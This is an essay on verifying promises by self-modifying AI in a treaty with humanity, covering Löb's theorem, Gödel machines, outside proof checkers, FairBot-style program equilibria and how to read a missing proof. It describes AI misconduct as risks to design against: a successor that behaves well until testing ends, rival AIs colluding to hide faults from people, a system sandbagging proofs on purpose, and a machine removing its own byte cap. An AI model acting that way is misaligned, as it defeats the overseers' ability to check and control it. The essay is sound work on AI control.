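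The method requires assuming that L(t) holds for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that if a *Mahlo cardinal* exists (an infinite size much larger than the first inaccessible ones), this assumption is true in some model. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, but a treaty party might reasonably hesitate to rely on their existence. The method also fits safety properties better than open-ended promises, because if each version promises only that the job will get done eventually, every version could leave it to the next.

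MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the project partly tested whether working only in theory had hidden engineering difficulties. It had, and the most important came from HOL's *polymorphism*, which lets one definition apply to many types of data. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code, but the paper left an actual self-modifying system for future work.

Other researchers have proposed changing the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system for estimating truth from incomplete arguments might be able to trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to estimates. But nobody has a clear picture of how such an estimator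 would work, and a treaty that used one would rely on estimates instead of proofs.

### The Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presented a design for a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The system starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. The search continues until it finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now will achieve more than leaving the code alone. The machine then switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

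"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to look for better code, so when the machine switches, it has proved that further searching isn't worth the delay. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove.

Those limits are severe because the machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful with its axioms, memory and time. Schmidhuber argues that people couldn't do much about such improvements either, but engineers often adopt changes because they work in tests. The successor problem also returns if the new program keeps a proof searcher, because the program's value then depends on whether the theorems the searcher finds later are true.

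The larger problem for a treaty is that the machine proves a change is useful, not that it is safe. If removing the byte cap would help with its task, the machine would remove it. To prevent this, the parties would have to add the agreed term to the theorem that every rewrite must satisfy.

Some later systems named after Gödel don't require proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof for each update with statistical evidence, and limit the total risk over the series of updates because small risks add up. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code and choose among the results without formal proofs. They find that an agent's score on programming tests can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. Tests are a practical way to find better programs, but a hostile successor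 could behave well until the tests were over.

### Why an outside checker helps

Most of these difficulties disappear if people keep the proof checker outside the system and never let the system change it. People then decide once which logic to trust, and no version has to trust the next because the checker verifies a finished proof about each new program.

The outside logic can also be stronger than the one the system uses. Suppose every version reasons in T₀, and the outside checker accepts proofs in T₁, which includes the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A proof about any version can use that axiom, so the theories never get weaker from one version to the next. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* similarly prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level" because it might be easier to show that the resulting AI has desirable properties.

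One drawback is delay, particularly if the parties wait some weeks before acting on each proof. A system that starts a thousand helper programs an hour can't submit each one for checking, so its own proof would have to cover whatever the helpers do, for example by showing that all their messages pass through the same byte counter.

The parties may also need a faster checker as proofs grow. Fallenstein and Kumar point to Milawa, a proof assistant that lets users replace its entire checker if they prove that the old one could already prove everything the new one accepts. That rule suits a treaty because a replacement can't add new axioms unnoticed. But a bug in the old checker could let in a replacement designed to accept invalid proofs, so people should also run other checkers on the proof that justifies the replacement, as with the proof about con-leche.

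### "I will if you will"

So far the system's promise has been unconditional. The parties may prefer promises that depend on each other, such as "I keep the term if you do". But if each side promises only this, both can refuse to keep the term without breaking a promise.

The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two prisoners, A and B, each choose whether to stay silent or inform on the other. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at MIRI, uses these sentences:

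| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2 years each | A serves 4, B serves 1 |
| **A informs** | A serves 1, B serves 4 | 3 years each |

A and B each serve a year less by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform and serve three years, although they would have served two if both had stayed silent.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Consider this one:

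```
if the other program's text is the same as mine, stay silent
otherwise, inform
```

If both players submit this program, both serve two years. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program informs, and the player who switched serves at least three. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. But the arrangement is fragile, because one extra space in either text makes both programs inform.

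Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, found a sturdier program in 2014. *FairBot* stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent, and otherwise informs. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let A mean "the first FairBot stays silent" and B mean "the second FairBot stays silent":

1. From their code, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is.
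2. Suppose that T proves "A and B". Then T proves A and T proves B, so by step 1 both are true.
3. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B". Each FairBot can find the proof it needs, and both stay silent.

The theorem that stops a system from trusting its successor also lets two programs cooperate when each will do so only if it can prove the other will, even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot is one such program. Against a program that always informs, it finds no proof and informs too, so no opponent can exploit it as long as its logic is sound.

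The original FairBot may have to search forever, so Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. *DupocBot(k)* ("defect unless proof of cooperation") considers only proofs up to length k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that two copies cooperate whenever k is above a certain threshold. If k is too small, the searches may fail, and both programs defect even though neither was designed to exploit the other. Critch had assumed that the logic can confirm a proof of length ℓ with a second proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. The 2026 paper requires only, roughly, that the second proof's length be at most some fixed power of ℓ.

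### Humanity has no source code to submit

In a treaty between a superintelligence and humanity, only the superintelligence could submit a program, because human conduct depends on governments, elections and billions of brains. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that researchers had spent years trying to emulate a worm with only 302 neurons and still mostly didn't understand it. A program that keeps its side of the treaty only after proving that humanity will do the same would never find the proof.

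If Anyone Builds It concludes that two superintelligences could make deals this way, but that people can't make such deals with a superintelligence. Even if a young AI promised sincerely, people couldn't tell what it would do once it became a superintelligence. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. A proof checker partly solves this problem, because people can build and inspect it themselves, and the update rule would require a proof from the more capable version too. But this works only for terms that people can write as formulas, and only while they control which programs run.

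The parties can replace a condition about people's future conduct with one that a machine can observe. Suppose the system agrees to its byte cap for as long as people supply electricity, and `powered(s)` means that a trusted meter shows enough power in state s:

```
for every run t and every step i:
    if powered(t[j]) for every j ≤ i,
    then sent(t[i]) ≤ 1,000,000
```

The system can prove that its program obeys this without predicting anyone's behaviour. But once the power falls short, even briefly, the formula allows it to send anything. People would be wise to make some other benefit conditional instead of the cap.

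People could also write part of their side of the agreement as a program, such as a controller that releases power each day unless an inspector has recorded a breach. The system could verify the controller, but it would still have to trust people not to cut the cable. For small repeated exchanges, each side could start by cooperating and continue as long as the other cooperated the day before. Each side then needs a reliable record of the other's actions instead of its source code, but it can respond only after a breach, which is too late if the system has already sent out a copy of itself.

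Cooperation between programs could also harm people. If the parties use rival AIs to look for faults in a superintelligence's specification, those AIs may be able to read and verify one another's code. They could then make binding agreements not to report a fault, and the people who rely on them could not join these agreements or easily detect them.

### What a missing proof means

If the system proposes an update without a proof, the update does not run, but people still have to decide whether the system is dishonest or has just failed to find a proof.

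*If Anyone Builds It* compares AI promises to used cars. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. But if sellers can tell that the buyer doesn't know good cars from bad, they will offer broken ones. A reliable mechanic's certificate would solve this, and if every working car could get one cheaply, a car without one would almost certainly be broken. A formal proof resembles the certificate, except that some good programs can't get one.

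How much a missing proof reveals therefore depends on how often compliant programs fail to get a proof. Suppose half of all proposed updates comply with the term, and the others never get a proof:

| Compliant updates that get a proof | Chance that an update without one complies |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

The first row may be realistic for a byte cap on a program designed to be easy to verify, where a missing proof is a serious warning. The last row is more realistic for a complicated term about a large neural network, where a missing proof is weak evidence of anything. Better provers will help, but they won't eliminate honest failures. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure can correctly certify every possible self-improvement, and avoids this limit only by restricting the proposals and how long their evaluation may run.

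People can't easily check a system's claim that it tried hard to find a proof and failed. They could measure its ability by asking for proofs about other programs they know are safe, but a hostile system could fail on purpose to make its later failures look normal. It would be better to also give the update to rival AIs. If one of them finds a proof, the update can run, whatever the reason for the first system's failure. If one finds an input that makes the update break the term, people can test that input to confirm it.

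An honest system that can't prove its fastest program safe can often offer a slower one with more checks, like the extra tests that Necula and Lee's producers could add. If a system refuses every such alternative, people have more reason to suspect it than they did when it first failed to provide a proof. A system that objects to revealing its design has a better excuse for refusing, but it could offer a zero-knowledge proof where one is practical.

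The treaty shouldn't treat every missing proof as a breach. If the other parties responded by abandoning their own promises, an honest failure to find a proof could end the agreement, just as two DupocBots inform on each other when their search is too short. The system should instead forgo the update and keep running the old version under its existing proof. Sometimes the old version will be unsafe to keep, for instance because someone has found a flaw in the hardware description that its proof relies on. The parties should therefore keep a much simpler program ready, with an already checked proof that doesn't depend on the same description.
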